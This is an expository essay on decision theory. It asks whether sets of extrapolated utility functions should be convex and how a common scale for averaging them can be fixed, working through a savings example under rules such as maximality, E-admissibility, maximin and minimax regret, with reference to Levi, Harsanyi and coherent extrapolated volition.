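# Convexity and common scales in a set of extrapolated utility functions

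## What is being mixed: extrapolations, utility functions and scales

A person's extrapolated values are what that person would value under some idealization, such as knowing more facts, weighing more arguments or reflecting for longer. Arbital's article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives an everyday example. A friend asks you for orange juice from a refrigerator that turns out to hold only lemonade. You bring the lemonade, because your friend would want it if he knew what was in the refrigerator. The article also describes a more ambitious use of the idea, a theory on which asking what is right amounts to asking what an idealized version of oneself would want.

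The idealization gives one answer in the lemonade case, but it may give several for larger questions. A woman who learned more and thought longer might end up caring most about her family or most about strangers abroad, and the description "learned more and thought longer" need not settle which. Decision theorists can write each result as a utility function, which assigns numbers to options, and the results together form a set. Someone who has to act for the woman must know what belongs in that set, including whether a compromise between two results belongs, in the form of a weighted average of the two functions. If every such average belongs, the set is *convex*. Philosophers and statisticians have argued about convexity since the 1970s, mostly for sets of probabilities. Much of that argument carries over to values, but averaging values raises a difficulty about units that averaging probabilities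 does not.

### Why one person's values extrapolate in several ways

The word "extrapolated" comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which argued that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The proposal covers everyone alive, but Yudkowsky starts with one man, Fred, who decides on box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. Since the diamond is in box B, Fred's *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B.

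That is a very short extrapolation, and any two people would do it the same way. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and asks how Fred would want someone to design one. Fred would need years of education, new skills, and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky wrote that versions of Fred who went through all this in different branches of history would not write identical programs and would probably build different AIs.

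He calls this *spread*, and it occurs where the extrapolated volition becomes unpredictable, intractable or random. In his example, you might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on facts that are truly random, unknown, or too hard to compute. He distinguishes spread from *muddle* and *distance*. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your present self.

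More idealization does not reliably reduce spread. If you are unsure what kind of person to become, that doubt may affect many later decisions. But idealization can also reduce spread, since someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer.

The choice of extrapolation method is another source of multiplicity, one unrelated to chance. The Arbital article lists three directions in which to extrapolate a mind: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more reflectivity, meaning self-knowledge and to some degree self-control. It notes that the third raises further questions about which parts of the self should control which other parts. Two people could answer those questions differently, apply their answers to the same woman with perfect accuracy, and reach different values for her. It therefore helps to speak of a *standard*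 of idealization, and to call an extrapolation *admissible* if the chosen standard does not rule it out. A stricter standard leaves fewer admissible extrapolations, perhaps only one.

Yudkowsky wrote that when an extrapolation is doubtful, the system should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot now comprehend. He thought this might be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. Spread, muddle and distance should all weaken "do this" much faster than they weaken "don't do that". If the disorder grew too great, the system should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down, rather than guess.

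He did not hold this view very firmly. Later in the same essay he made these rules optional, because a system that required broad agreement for every positive step might never replace its designers' first, flawed rules with better ones. The underlying attitude seems to have lasted, though. In a remark quoted on LessWrong, a discussion site, he said that where extrapolation has several "attractors" (end states into which many starting points lead), the system should keep acceptable avenues open and not try to decide the matter itself. That is sensible advice when waiting does little harm, but it is less help to someone who must commit money or choose a patient's treatment this week.

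Yudkowsky did not describe spread, muddle and distance in terms of a set of utility functions. He called the three terms "ad hoc" and expected to replace them with something more elegant. He did write down a utility function in the essay to show how much a short list of moral principles would leave out, but he cautioned that "Human psychology doesn't run on utility functions". Modelling spread as a set of utility functions, one for each admissible extrapolation, is a later formal reading. A bare set omits how likely each extrapolation is, such as the 30% probability in the banana example.

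With the formal reading, we can draw on an existing body of theory. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, represents a decision maker's values by a set of "permissible" utility functions, an approach he had been developing since the 1970s. He was concerned with people who have not resolved a conflict in their present values or beliefs, and his account does not involve idealization. But the formal object is the same, and so are the questions about what else the set should include.

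### What a utility function measures

The simplest utility functions record only the order of preference, giving a higher number to a preferred option. Such numbers cannot be meaningfully averaged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two pairs of options, one with order-only utilities of 2 and 4 and the other with 0 and 5. The first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Replacing the 5 with a 10 keeps the options in the same order but raises the second pair's average to 5, which is now the higher of the two.

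To get numbers whose distances mean something, decision theorists use choices among lotteries. A *lottery* here is an option that yields other options with stated probabilities. Frank Ramsey suggested the method in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed it in 1944. The encyclopedia's illustration involves three holidays. You prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. How close is Bangkok to Cardiff? Imagine a lottery that gives you Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and adjust the probability until you are indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. Say that this happens at 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, then Bangkok must have

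1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

We chose the 0 and the 1 arbitrarily. If we had assigned 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, the same indifference would have given Bangkok 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 5 = 4. Each number in the new assignment (1, 4, 5) is four times its counterpart in the old one (0, 3/4, 1), plus one. Both assignments represent the same preferences over the three cities and every lottery among them. In general, if *u* represents someone's preferences over lotteries, so does *a·u + b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. The constant *b* moves the zero and the constant *a* changes the unit, much as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Bangkok stays three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on all of these scales, but the size of the gap between Amsterdam and Cardiff has no meaning on its own.

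Suppose that two people agree on everything above, down to the 3/4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Cardiff might still be a dream come true for one of them and merely the best of a bad lot for the other. Their choices among lotteries would not reveal this difference, so those choices don't justify saying that one person's gain equals or exceeds the other's. The encyclopedia makes this point about two people, but it seems to apply just as well to two extrapolations of one person. The lottery method cannot show that the extrapolations share a unit, since it measures each function only against itself. Perhaps some further argument could show that they inherit one from the mind they both started from.

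The method also makes the strong assumption that every admissible extrapolation is a fully decided version of the person. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions require a preference or an indifference between any two lotteries, so any remaining indecision shows up only as disagreement between functions.

### Mixtures, hulls and credal sets

A *mixture* of two utility functions *u* and *v* is a weighted average of them. Pick a weight *w* between 0 and 1. For every option *x*, the mixture has the value

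*m(x) = w·u(x) + (1 − w)·v(x)*.

With *w* = 1/2, this is the simple average of the two functions. Mixtures of three or more functions work the same way, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. The *convex hull* of a set is the set together with every mixture of its members. If two distinct functions are pictured as points, their hull is the line segment between them. Adding a third function that is not on the same line makes the hull a filled triangle. A set is convex when it already contains every mixture of its members.

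A mixture of *u* and *v* is a way of evaluating options, not an option one could choose. It is easy to confuse with a lottery because both involve weights that sum to one. But a lottery between two uses of a sum of money is an option, since one could toss a coin and spend the money accordingly.

Most of the literature on convexity concerns belief. A *credal set* is a set of probability functions that together represent an unsettled state of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) suggests thinking of it as a committee in which each function represents one member's opinions and the whole committee represents you. The entry also allows that sets of functions can reasonably represent a conflicted person's beliefs and values together. Levi required credal sets to be convex, but others reject this requirement. A set is convex if, whenever it contains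 *p* and *q*, it also contains *λp + (1 − λ)q* for every *λ* from 0 to 1.

The parallel between beliefs and values has a gap in it. If one member of the committee puts the chance of rain at 0.2 and another puts it at 0.6, their half-and-half average is 0.4, and nobody has to choose a unit first. Every probability function assigns 0 to the impossible and 1 to the certain, so all of them come on one scale already. Utility functions have no such pair of fixed points. To average them in a definite way one needs a *common scale*, a choice of unit that makes differences in one function comparable with differences in another. (Some rules for acting on a set need a shared zero as well.)

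An option is *E-admissible* (Levi's term) if it is best according to at least one function in the set. "Admissible" by itself describes only extrapolations, never options. E-admissibility is one of several tests an agent might apply to the options.

### The savings example

Suppose that an agent manages a person's savings, cannot consult her, and must now commit the whole sum to one of three uses. Option A endows her family. Option B funds global health. Option C founds a school in her town. Two extrapolations of her values are admissible, *u* and *v*, with these utilities:

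| | A: family | B: global health | C: local school |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | 1 | 0 | *c* |
| *v* | 0 | 1 | *c* |
| half-and-half average | 0.5 | 0.5 | *c* |

The example has two versions, one with *c* = 0.4 and one with *c* = 0.6. They describe different preferences, whatever scale the utilities are written on. When *c* is 0.6, the woman described by *u* is indifferent between the school and a lottery with a 60% chance of endowing the family and a 40% chance of funding global health. When *c* is 0.4, a 40% chance for the family is enough to make her indifferent. The same holds for *v* with the family and global health exchanged.

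Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, used this pattern for two allied leaders, George and Tony, who disagree about a war. George ranks staying the course first and cutting and running last. Tony ranks them the other way round, and both put a phased withdrawal in between. Each leader's scores run from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best. Levi calls the middle option "second worst" if both leaders score it below 0.5, and "second best" if both score it at 0.5 or more. The arithmetic is the same for *u* and *v*, although they differ about what is worth having, while Levi's leaders differ only about the probabilities of the possible consequences.

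If the set contains only *u* and *v*, A and B are E-admissible in both versions, but C is not, because neither extrapolation ranks the school first. The half-and-half average gives A and B 0.5 each, so it ranks the school last when *c* is 0.4 and first when *c* is 0.6. When *c* is 0.6, an agent who may choose any E-admissible option may therefore found the school if the average is in the set. She may not if the set contains only *u* and *v*, even though the school is closer in utility to the best option than to the worst under both extrapolations.

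But the average depends on how the table was written. Multiplying every number in the row for *v* by ten gives 0, 10, 10*c*, which changes the unit but not the preferences. With *c* = 0.6, the half-and-half average is now 0.5 for the family, 5 for global health and 3.3 for the school, so global health comes first. Adding a constant to the row would not change the ranking, because it raises all three averages by the same amount. The original table already uses a normalization, a rule that fixes a common scale. It runs both functions from 0 to 1, which looks natural, but other rules exist. Even if the agent learned that the woman had an even chance of turning out like *u* or like *v*, it would still have to decide how much one unit of *u* is worth in units of *v*.

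To act on the half-and-half average of *u* and *v*, the agent must first determine whether it belongs in the set and whether "half-and-half" means anything before she has chosen a scale.

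## Choosing the test an option must pass, and whether mixtures can change the result

The agent may not need to know whether the average of *u* and *v* belongs in the set. Under some tests, adding the average or any other mixture changes no verdict. Under others, it can make a passing option fail or a failing option pass. It therefore makes sense to choose the test first, and to consider mixtures only if they can change that test's verdicts.

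### Unanimity tests

The most cautious policy is a *unanimity test*, which an option passes only if every admissible extrapolation endorses it. Endorsing an option can mean ranking it best or ranking it at least as high as some default, such as leaving the money in the bank.

Mixtures make no difference in either sense, and the proof takes two lines. Let *x* be best under both *u* and *v*, let *y* be any other option, and let *w* be any weight from 0 to 1. Then

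*u(x) ≥ u(y)* and *v(x) ≥ v(y)*,

so *w·u(x) + (1 − w)·v(x) ≥ w·u(y) + (1 − w)·v(y)*.

The two sides of the second line are the mixture's values for *x* and *y*, so *x* is best under the mixture too. The same argument covers the other sense of "endorses" if *y* is the default. It also works for three or more functions and for strict inequalities.

So adding mixtures cannot make a passing option fail. It also cannot make a failing option pass, because the original functions are still in the convex hull. Suppose leaving the savings in the bank has utility 0.3 under both *u* and *v*. The half-and-half average gives the family endowment 0.5, which is more than the bank, but the endowment fails however many mixtures favour it, because *v* gives it 0. The school passes in both versions of the example, with or without mixtures. None of this requires a common scale, since multiplying every value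 of *v* by ten does not change how *v* ranks the options.

*Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal 2025) starts with a person's comparisons between options and collects every utility function that agrees with all of them. If there are finitely many options, the only rankings all these functions share are the person's original comparisons and those that follow from them by transitivity. By the proof above, the set also contains every mixture of its members. So if a standard of idealization settles only some comparisons and admits every function that respects them, the set of extrapolated utility functions is already convex. A dispute about mixtures can arise only if the standard imposes further requirements on the functions.

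### Tests that mixtures can break

An agent that mainly wants to avoid disasters might reject any option that comes last under some admissible extrapolation. When *c* is 0.4 and only *u* and *v* are admissible, only the school passes this test, because global health is last under *u* and the family is last under *v*. But the school is last under every mixture whose weight on *u* is strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, including the half-and-half average. If mixtures are also admissible, the agent rejects all three options.

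The proof fails here because the school beats global health under *u* but the family under *v*. An option avoids last place by beating any one other option, and that can be a different option under each function. By contrast, testing whether an option is best, or at least as good as the default, involves the same comparisons under every function. When *c* is 0.6 the problem disappears, because every mixture gives either the family or global health at most 0.5, so the school still beats at least one of them.

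Another relaxed test accepts any option whose *loss*, the amount by which its utility falls short of the best, is within a fixed limit. If an option's loss is at most 0.6 under *u* and under *v*, it is at most 0.6 under every mixture. This is because the loss under a mixture is at most the weighted average of the two losses. The highest value under the mixture cannot exceed the weighted average of the two functions' highest values, and it is usually lower because no single option achieves both. With *c* at 0.4, the school's loss is 0.6 under each function and only 0.1 under their even average.

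This works only if the agent keeps the mixture on its original scale. The average of *u* and *v* has values between 0.4 and 0.5, so stretching it to run from 0 to 1, as *u* and *v* do, multiplies all the differences by ten. The school's loss becomes 1, and a test that tolerates a loss of 0.6 now rejects the school.

Stretching does less harm when the tolerance is small. If an option is within 0.1 of the best under both functions, its loss under a stretched mixture of the two cannot exceed 0.2. This is because functions that both rate one option so highly cannot cancel each other out over all the others, which limits how much their mixture can be stretched.

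In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a converse to the result of the two-line proof. If a utility function over lotteries always respects the unanimous rankings of several others, it must be a weighted sum of them plus a constant. So mixtures, up to a change of unit and zero, are essentially the only functions an agent could add to a finite set without changing its unanimous rankings.

Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that this result still holds approximately when there are small errors. The added function never contradicts a unanimous ranking by more than *ε* if and only if some weighted sum of the other functions, plus a constant, is within *ε*/2 of it at every option.

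One of Nascimento's examples has three prizes and two people with opposite preferences. The first wants the highest possible chance of winning prize 1, the second wants the lowest, and neither cares how the remaining chance is divided between prizes 2 and 3. A decision maker who values the three prizes at 0, 0.8 and 1 prefers prize 3 to prize 2 by 0.2. By the theorem, the decision maker's function is therefore within 0.1 of a weighted sum of the two people's functions. If prize 2 were worth 0, the difference would equal the decision maker's whole range of values, and the theorem would give no useful information.

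Nascimento's tolerance, *ε*, applies to the added function, not to the options, so the theorem does not replace the argument about losses. The theorem has the same weakness about units as that argument, because rescaling the added function changes how much disagreement a given *ε* allows. Rescaling the individual functions changes nothing, because adjusting the weights compensates for it.

### Rules for when no option passes

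In the savings example, no option is best under both functions, and the agent has no default because it must spend the money. It therefore needs a rule that always returns at least one option. Four rules recur in the literature on credal sets, and each applies equally to a set of utility functions.

*Maximality* rejects an option only if some single alternative is better under every function. Adding mixtures to the set doesn't change which options it rejects, because an alternative that beats the option under *u* and *v* also beats it under all their mixtures, by the two-line proof with strict inequalities.

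*E-admissibility* keeps the options that are best under at least one function. Adding mixtures to the set cannot remove an option, because the function under which it was best is still there, but it can let in a new one. When *c* is 0.6, for example, the school is best under every mixture whose weight on *u* is between 0.4 and 0.6, including the half-and-half average.

*Maximin* scores each option by the lowest utility that any function in the set gives it, and picks the option with the highest score. Adding mixtures of the functions to the set doesn't change these scores, because a weighted average of two numbers is never below the smaller one.

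*Minimax regret* scores each option by its largest loss under any function and picks the option with the lowest score. Adding mixtures again doesn't change the result, because an option's loss under a mixture of *u* and *v* is at most the larger of its losses under *u* and *v*. Both this rule and maximin compare numbers from different functions, so they need a common scale even without mixtures.

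The table shows which options each test or rule keeps. A is the family, B is global health and C is the school. Mixtures keep their original scale.

| Test or rule | *c* = 0.4, *u* and *v* only | *c* = 0.4, with all mixtures | *c* = 0.6, *u* and *v* only | *c* = 0.6, with all mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best under every function | none | none | none | none |
| At least as good as a default worth 0.3 | C | C | C | C |
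| Not last under any function | C | **none** | C | C |
| Within 0.6 of the best under every function | C | C | C | C |
| Maximality | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| E-admissibility | A, B | A, B | A, B | **A, B, C** |
| Maximin | C | C | C | C |
| Minimax regret | C | C | C | C |

Mixtures change the result in only two places. Among the four rules that always return at least one option, mixtures affect only E-admissibility, and only when the compromise option is good enough.

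The maximin and minimax regret entries depend on the note about scale. If the agent rescaled every mixture to run from 0 to 1, then with *c* at 0.4 the school would have utility 0 and loss 1 under the even average. Both rules would then rank all three options equally instead of favouring the school.

### Maximality or E-admissibility

In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues describe an example in which three of these rules give three different answers. Option *f* pays 1 in the first of two states and nothing in the second. Option *g* pays 1 in the second state and nothing in the first. Option *h* pays 0.4 in either state. The decision maker's credal set contains every probability from 0.25 to 0.75 for the first state, so the expected utilities of *f* and *g* each range from 0.25 to 0.75.

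Maximin selects *h* alone, since its guaranteed 0.4 is better than the worst case of 0.25 for *f* and *g*. E-admissibility selects *f* and *g*, because at every probability in the set at least one of them has an expected utility of 0.5 or more, which is higher than *h*'s 0.4. Maximality keeps all three, since no option beats another at every probability in the set. This credal set is already convex, so the disagreement does not come from mixing.

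*Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, argues against keeping *h*. A coin toss between *f* and *g* has an expected utility of 0.5 whatever the probability of the states, while *h* has a utility of only 0.4. Any lottery between *f* and *g* that gives *f* a chance between 0.4 and 0.6 also beats *h* in both states. This is an instance of a theorem that David Pearce published in 1984. If an option is not best under any probability function, then some lottery over the available options is better than it in every state. Seidenfeld and colleagues accordingly adopt an axiom they call Mixing, under which an option that would be unacceptable with all the lotteries on the menu is also unacceptable without them. Maximality violates this axiom.

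Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, rejects the axiom and prefers maximality. Bradley finds it odd that an option's failure on a larger menu should count against it on the menu you actually face. The main complaint against E-admissibility is that it violates *union consistency*. If you would choose steak from a menu of steak and fish, and also from a menu of steak and chicken, union consistency requires that steak be acceptable when all three are available.

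Bradley's counterexample uses a coin of unknown bias. One bet wins £10 on heads and loses £5 on tails, a second wins £10 on tails and loses £5 on heads, and the third option is not to bet. Not betting is E-admissible against either bet alone, because the coin might be biased against that bet. When both bets are on offer, not betting is no longer E-admissible, because whatever the bias, at least one bet has an expected gain of £2.50 or more.

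The school is in the same position. With *u* and *v* alone, it is E-admissible against the family because *v* ranks it above the family, and against global health because *u* ranks it above global health, but it is not E-admissible against both together. Admitting every mixture of *u* and *v* removes this inconsistency when *c* is 0.6, but not when *c* is 0.4.

Union consistency is less convincing in these cases than in the restaurant case. The school passes the first comparison because *v* might be right, but passes the second because *u* might be right. When both rivals are available, each does well under the utility function on which the other does badly. A defender of E-admissibility can say that this is why the verdict should change.

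Much of the disagreement disappears if the agent can toss a coin. A fair toss between the family and global health has an expected utility of 0.5 under both *u* and *v*. When *c* is 0.4, this beats the school under both, so maximality rejects the school. When *c* is 0.6, maximality keeps the school, because no lottery between the other two options beats it under both functions. A lottery that gives the family a chance of *x* has an expected utility of *x* under *u* and 1 − *x* under *v*, and these cannot both exceed 0.6. E-admissibility gives the same results when the set includes every mixture.

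The match follows from a theorem by the statistician Peter Walley, which Schervish and colleagues cite. Walley showed that the two rules coincide when the menu contains all lotteries over its options and the credal set is convex and closed (meaning it includes its boundary). Since maximality ignores mixtures of *u* and *v*, an agent who accepts maximality and can randomize freely gets the same result whether or not it admits them.

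Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, proves a version of this for sets of utility functions and describes two ways it can fail. The first involves ties. Suppose a fourth option, A′, does as much for the family as A and also a little for global health, so it has utility 1 under *u* and 0.1 under *v*. A still ties with A′ for best under *u*, so A stays E-admissible even though A′ is better under *v*. Bradley notices the same defect and would repair it by discarding any E-admissible option that is sometimes worse and never better than another E-admissible option.

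The second kind of failure occurs when the set lacks part of its boundary. Schervish and colleagues construct a case with three states in which one option ties for best at a single boundary point of the credal set. Removing that point makes the option E-inadmissible but leaves it maximal. An agent with a short list of extrapolations and all their mixtures avoids this problem, because the convex hull of finitely many functions is closed.

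Even Bradley treats maximality only as a minimum requirement. Suppose one bet pays £1 if the next toss of a coin lands heads, and another pays £1.01 if the next ten tosses all land heads and a penny otherwise. The second bet looks much worse, but it is still maximal if the coin might be certain to land tails, because in that case it pays a penny more than the first. E-admissibility does not exclude it either.

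The economist Amartya Sen went further than Bradley and argued that being maximal is enough to make an option a rational choice. *Optimization and Beyond* (2024) disputes this for incomplete rankings. It argues that a person whose ranking is too incomplete to have a best option faces a hard choice, and that picking any maximal option is not a justified way to resolve it. It notes that Levi would also have rejected Sen's proposal, since he limited rational choice to options that are best under some permissible value function.

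It seems fairly clear that the savings agent should not found the school when *c* is 0.4 if it can toss a coin instead. If it can't, the two rules conflict, and the choice between them depends on whether losing to an unavailable lottery counts against an option.

### Worst cases and infrafunctions

Maximin and minimax regret avoid this dispute by selecting the school in both versions, but each has its own problems. Bradley illustrates one of maximin's problems with two bets on another coin of unknown bias. The first bet pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails. The second pays £2 on heads and £8 on tails. Their worst expected payoffs are £0 and £2, so maximin selects the second.

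Now suppose you get the bet you chose only if a fair die lands odd. If it lands even, you get £6 on tails and nothing on heads, whichever bet you chose. The worst expected payoffs are now £3 for the first bet and £1 for the second, so maximin selects the first bet instead of the second, even though your choice doesn't affect what you get when the die lands even.

A problem with minimax regret is that adding an option can change its choice between the existing ones, as the savings example with *c* at 0.4 shows. Between the family and the school, the family's largest loss is 0.4 and the school's is 0.6, so the rule selects the family. By symmetry, it selects global health over the school. With all three available, the largest losses of the family and global health rise to 1 while the school's stays at 0.6, so the rule selects the school, which it rejected in both two-way comparisons. Bradley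 finds the same pattern in the example with the two bets and not betting.

Combining rules doesn't necessarily help. Levi used maximin to choose among E-admissible options, and Bradley objects that this makes the choice depend on options nobody takes. In the savings example, if only the family and the school are available, both are E-admissible and maximin selects the school. Adding global health makes the school E-inadmissible when *c* is 0.4. The agent then chooses between the family and global health, which tie at 0, so it could endow the family because global health became available.

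*Infrafunctions and robust optimization*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, presents a more general theory of worst-case evaluation. An *infrafunction* is a closed, convex set of utility functions together with the rule that a lottery's value is its lowest expected utility under any function in the set. With *u* and *v*, a lottery that endows the family with probability *x* and funds global health otherwise has the value min(*x*, 1 − *x*), which is highest, at 0.5, for a fair coin toss. So the best available choice is to toss the coin when *c* is 0.4 and to found the school when *c* is 0.6.

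No single utility function can make a coin toss strictly better than both of its prizes, because an expected utility always lies between the utilities of the prizes. An infrafunction can, which is the main reason the post considers infrafunctions. Designers sometimes want an AI system to act randomly, but a system that maximizes one utility function has a reason to modify itself so that it no longer does. An agent with an infrafunction may have no such reason. A drawback of the post's method of updating is that how the agent should revise its infrafunction after seeing something depends on what it would have done had it seen something else.

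One application concerns an agent that suspects errors in its own utility function. It considers every function that is close to its own on average over a reference distribution of actions, such as the actions a human would take. It gets the best worst case by picking at random from the top-scoring slice of that distribution, a method known as *quantilization*.

The post also proves that every concave (hill-shaped) way of valuing lotteries, subject to a continuity condition, corresponds to exactly one closed, convex set of functions that also contains every continuous function that is nowhere below one of its members. Many different sets give the same values, because adding a mixture of existing members, or a function that lies above one of them, never lowers the worst case. Choosing the fullest of these sets makes the correspondence exact, but it gives no reason to think that every mixture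 or higher function it includes is an acceptable extrapolation of anyone's values.

### What pairwise preferences can reveal

If the agent learns only how a person ranks pairs of options, it cannot find out whether the mixtures are in the set.

The relevant theory began with Robert Aumann, who wrote in 1962 that the requirement to rank every pair is "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint" (quoted in McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*). For a person with incomplete preferences, Aumann looked for a single utility function that gives one lottery a higher expected utility than another whenever the person prefers it, and gives the two equal expected utilities whenever the person is indifferent. Evren explains that any option that maximizes such a function is maximal. The half-and-half average of *u* and *v* is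 such a function for the preferences that *u* and *v* share. But it ranks every pair, including those on which *u* and *v* disagree, so its ranking doesn't show where the person was undecided.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) used a set of functions instead. They gave conditions under which a person weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second. This is the unanimity test, with the second lottery as the default. Since the test gives the same results for a set and its hull, we cannot tell from the person's preferences which of the two represents them.

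McCarthy and colleagues prove an abstract version of the 2004 paper's uniqueness theorem. Two sets of functions represent the same preferences if and only if they generate the same collection when you add all the constant functions to each set, then include everything you can form by multiplying members by nonnegative numbers, adding the results and taking limits. Any set, including the one containing only *u* and *v*, generates the same collection as its convex hull, so the 2004 theorem implies that pairwise preferences cannot distinguish the two. Multiplying *v* by ten also leaves the collection unchanged, so the preferences do not determine a common scale either. Aumann's result concerned the existence of a single function, so the question of distinguishing a set from its hull did not arise.

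Choices from larger menus can reveal more. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove this for probabilities, assuming that a person considers an option acceptable exactly when it is best under some function in the credal set. For any probability function, they construct a menu whose options are all acceptable if and only if that function belongs to the set.

If the function gives two states equal chances, their menu consists of an option worth 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, an option worth 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and an option worth 0.5 in both. These are the numbers in the savings table with *c* set to 0.5. On the scale used there, among mixtures of *u* and *v*, the school then ties for best only under the half-and-half average. Under E-admissibility, the school is acceptable if the set includes that average and unacceptable if the set contains only *u* and *v*.

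If a person's values consist entirely of rankings of pairs, there is therefore no reason to distinguish the set of two extrapolations from its convex hull, which also contains their mixtures. But if choices from three or more options also express values, the two sets describe different people, and an agent must decide which person it is acting for. Levi argued that the set should always include the mixtures.

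## The case for admitting every mixture

In *Hard Choices*, Levi (1986) rejected the usual assumption in decision theory that a person with competing values still has a single ranking of her options. He argued that people often have to act before they have resolved a conflict in their values, and that they can do so rationally by choosing an option that is best under at least one evaluation they have not ruled out. On his account, someone torn between *u* and *v* has not ruled out the mixtures of the two, which are compromises between them.

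### Suspending judgment

Levi treats a person's principles, loyalties, projects and tastes as *value commitments*, which constrain how she may evaluate her options. His example in *Value Structures*, a chapter of *Hard Choices*, is Jones, who owes Smith money and can repay in cash, repay by check or not repay. If Jones accepts a duty to repay his debts, he must rank cash and check above not repaying, but the duty doesn't determine how he ranks cash against check. Leaving that ranking open differs from being indifferent, because a small discount for cash would make Jones prefer cash if he were indifferent, but may not if the ranking is open.

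Levi's later essay *The Second Worst in Practical Conflict* (2004) opens with the same contrast. Buridan's ass, the proverbial donkey stuck between two equally good options, does the best it can whichever it picks. A person with an unresolved conflict has no such assurance, because whichever option she picks, some valuation she takes seriously may rank another one higher.

A person's commitments together determine a set of permissible ways of evaluating. Levi calls this set a *value structure* in *Choice and Foreknowledge*, another chapter of the book.

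Jones's set is already convex, because his duty only settles comparisons between options. It is harder to say which other functions a person leaves open when they are undecided between two particular ones, such as *u* and *v*.

Levi uses the example of George and Tony, allies who disagree about a war but have to act together. If each argues from his own opinions, he begs the question against the other, so Levi has both retreat, at least for the sake of argument, to the views they share and suspend judgment on the rest. Further inquiry might settle their dispute, but they may have to act first.

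Suspending judgment is simplest with plain beliefs. Suppose you are certain that a lost key is in the kitchen and your brother is certain that it is in the car. To discuss it fairly, you both treat the kitchen and the car as possible locations. If you agree that the key must be in one or the other, you have no reason to add a third.

Levi thinks probability judgments and value judgments are neither true nor false, so they work differently from judgments that can be true or false. He adapts an argument from the statistician L. J. Savage. Suppose George, in suspense between his own probabilities and Tony's, gave each a 50% chance of being right. His probability for any event would then be the average of the two, so he would have a definite opinion instead of being in suspense. Levi concludes that suspense means being prepared to use either function, without wondering which is correct. Since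 neither is correct, nothing yet limits the permissible functions to those two.

This premise holds for some sets of extrapolations and fails for others. If *u* and *v* are rival forecasts of what the woman would value after one definite course of learning, then one of them may be true, like a claim about where the key is. In 1999 Levi distinguished *imprecise* probabilities, where a person is committed to one function but cannot identify it, from *indeterminate* probabilities, where she declines to single one out. An agent with two rival forecasts is in a position like that of a person with imprecise probabilities. If the standard of idealization leaves both *u* and *v* open even when all the facts are known, the agent's position is one of indeterminacy, which is the case Levi's argument covers.

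Averages can also arise from uncertainty between rival forecasts. Stewart (2015), in *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier*, uses an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the others are yellow or blue in unknown proportions. None of the 61 possible compositions gives yellow a probability of 1/180, but someone who thought it equally likely that the urn held no yellow balls or exactly one would give yellow that probability. Likewise, an agent with even odds on two forecasts might act on an average of *u* and *v*, if it had a common scale for them. That average would summarize the agent's uncertainty rather than describe a third thing that the woman might come to value.

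### What the two functions agree on

Levi does not let in every function. He requires a permissible function to preserve all the comparisons that the parties share, a condition he calls Paretian, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. George and Tony share their values and differ only in their probabilities, so a couple called Dick and Jane come closer to the savings example. Levi (1997), in *Pareto unanimity and consensus*, takes them from a paper by Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish. They agree on the probabilities and differ in how much they value the prizes. Any utility function that could resolve their difference must then be a weighted average of Dick's and Jane's, apart from a change of unit and zero. (Levi needs a separate reply for the case where they differ in both respects.)

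The shared comparisons have to include comparisons between lotteries. Among the three uses of the savings, *u* and *v* share no comparisons, since *u* ranks the family first, the school second and global health third, and *v* reverses the order. Every ranking of the three would therefore preserve what they share, including one with the school on top when *c* is only 0.01. Levi showed that if a person may use any ranking consistent with the shared comparisons between the options themselves, the options that come first in some such ranking are exactly the maximal ones, so E-admissibility reduces to maximality.

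Rankings of lotteries provide the missing information. When *c* is 0.4, *u* and *v* both rank a fair coin toss between the family and global health above the school. A function that preserves this ranking must rank at least one of the two prizes above the school, so it cannot rank the school first.

The mathematics behind Levi's claim is Harsanyi's theorem. In the compact version that Mongin (1994) states, an impartial observer only has to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever several individuals all are. The observer's function *U* then has the form

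*U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b*.

Harsanyi was thinking of a society, but the proof only uses the functions, so they may as well be extrapolations of one person.

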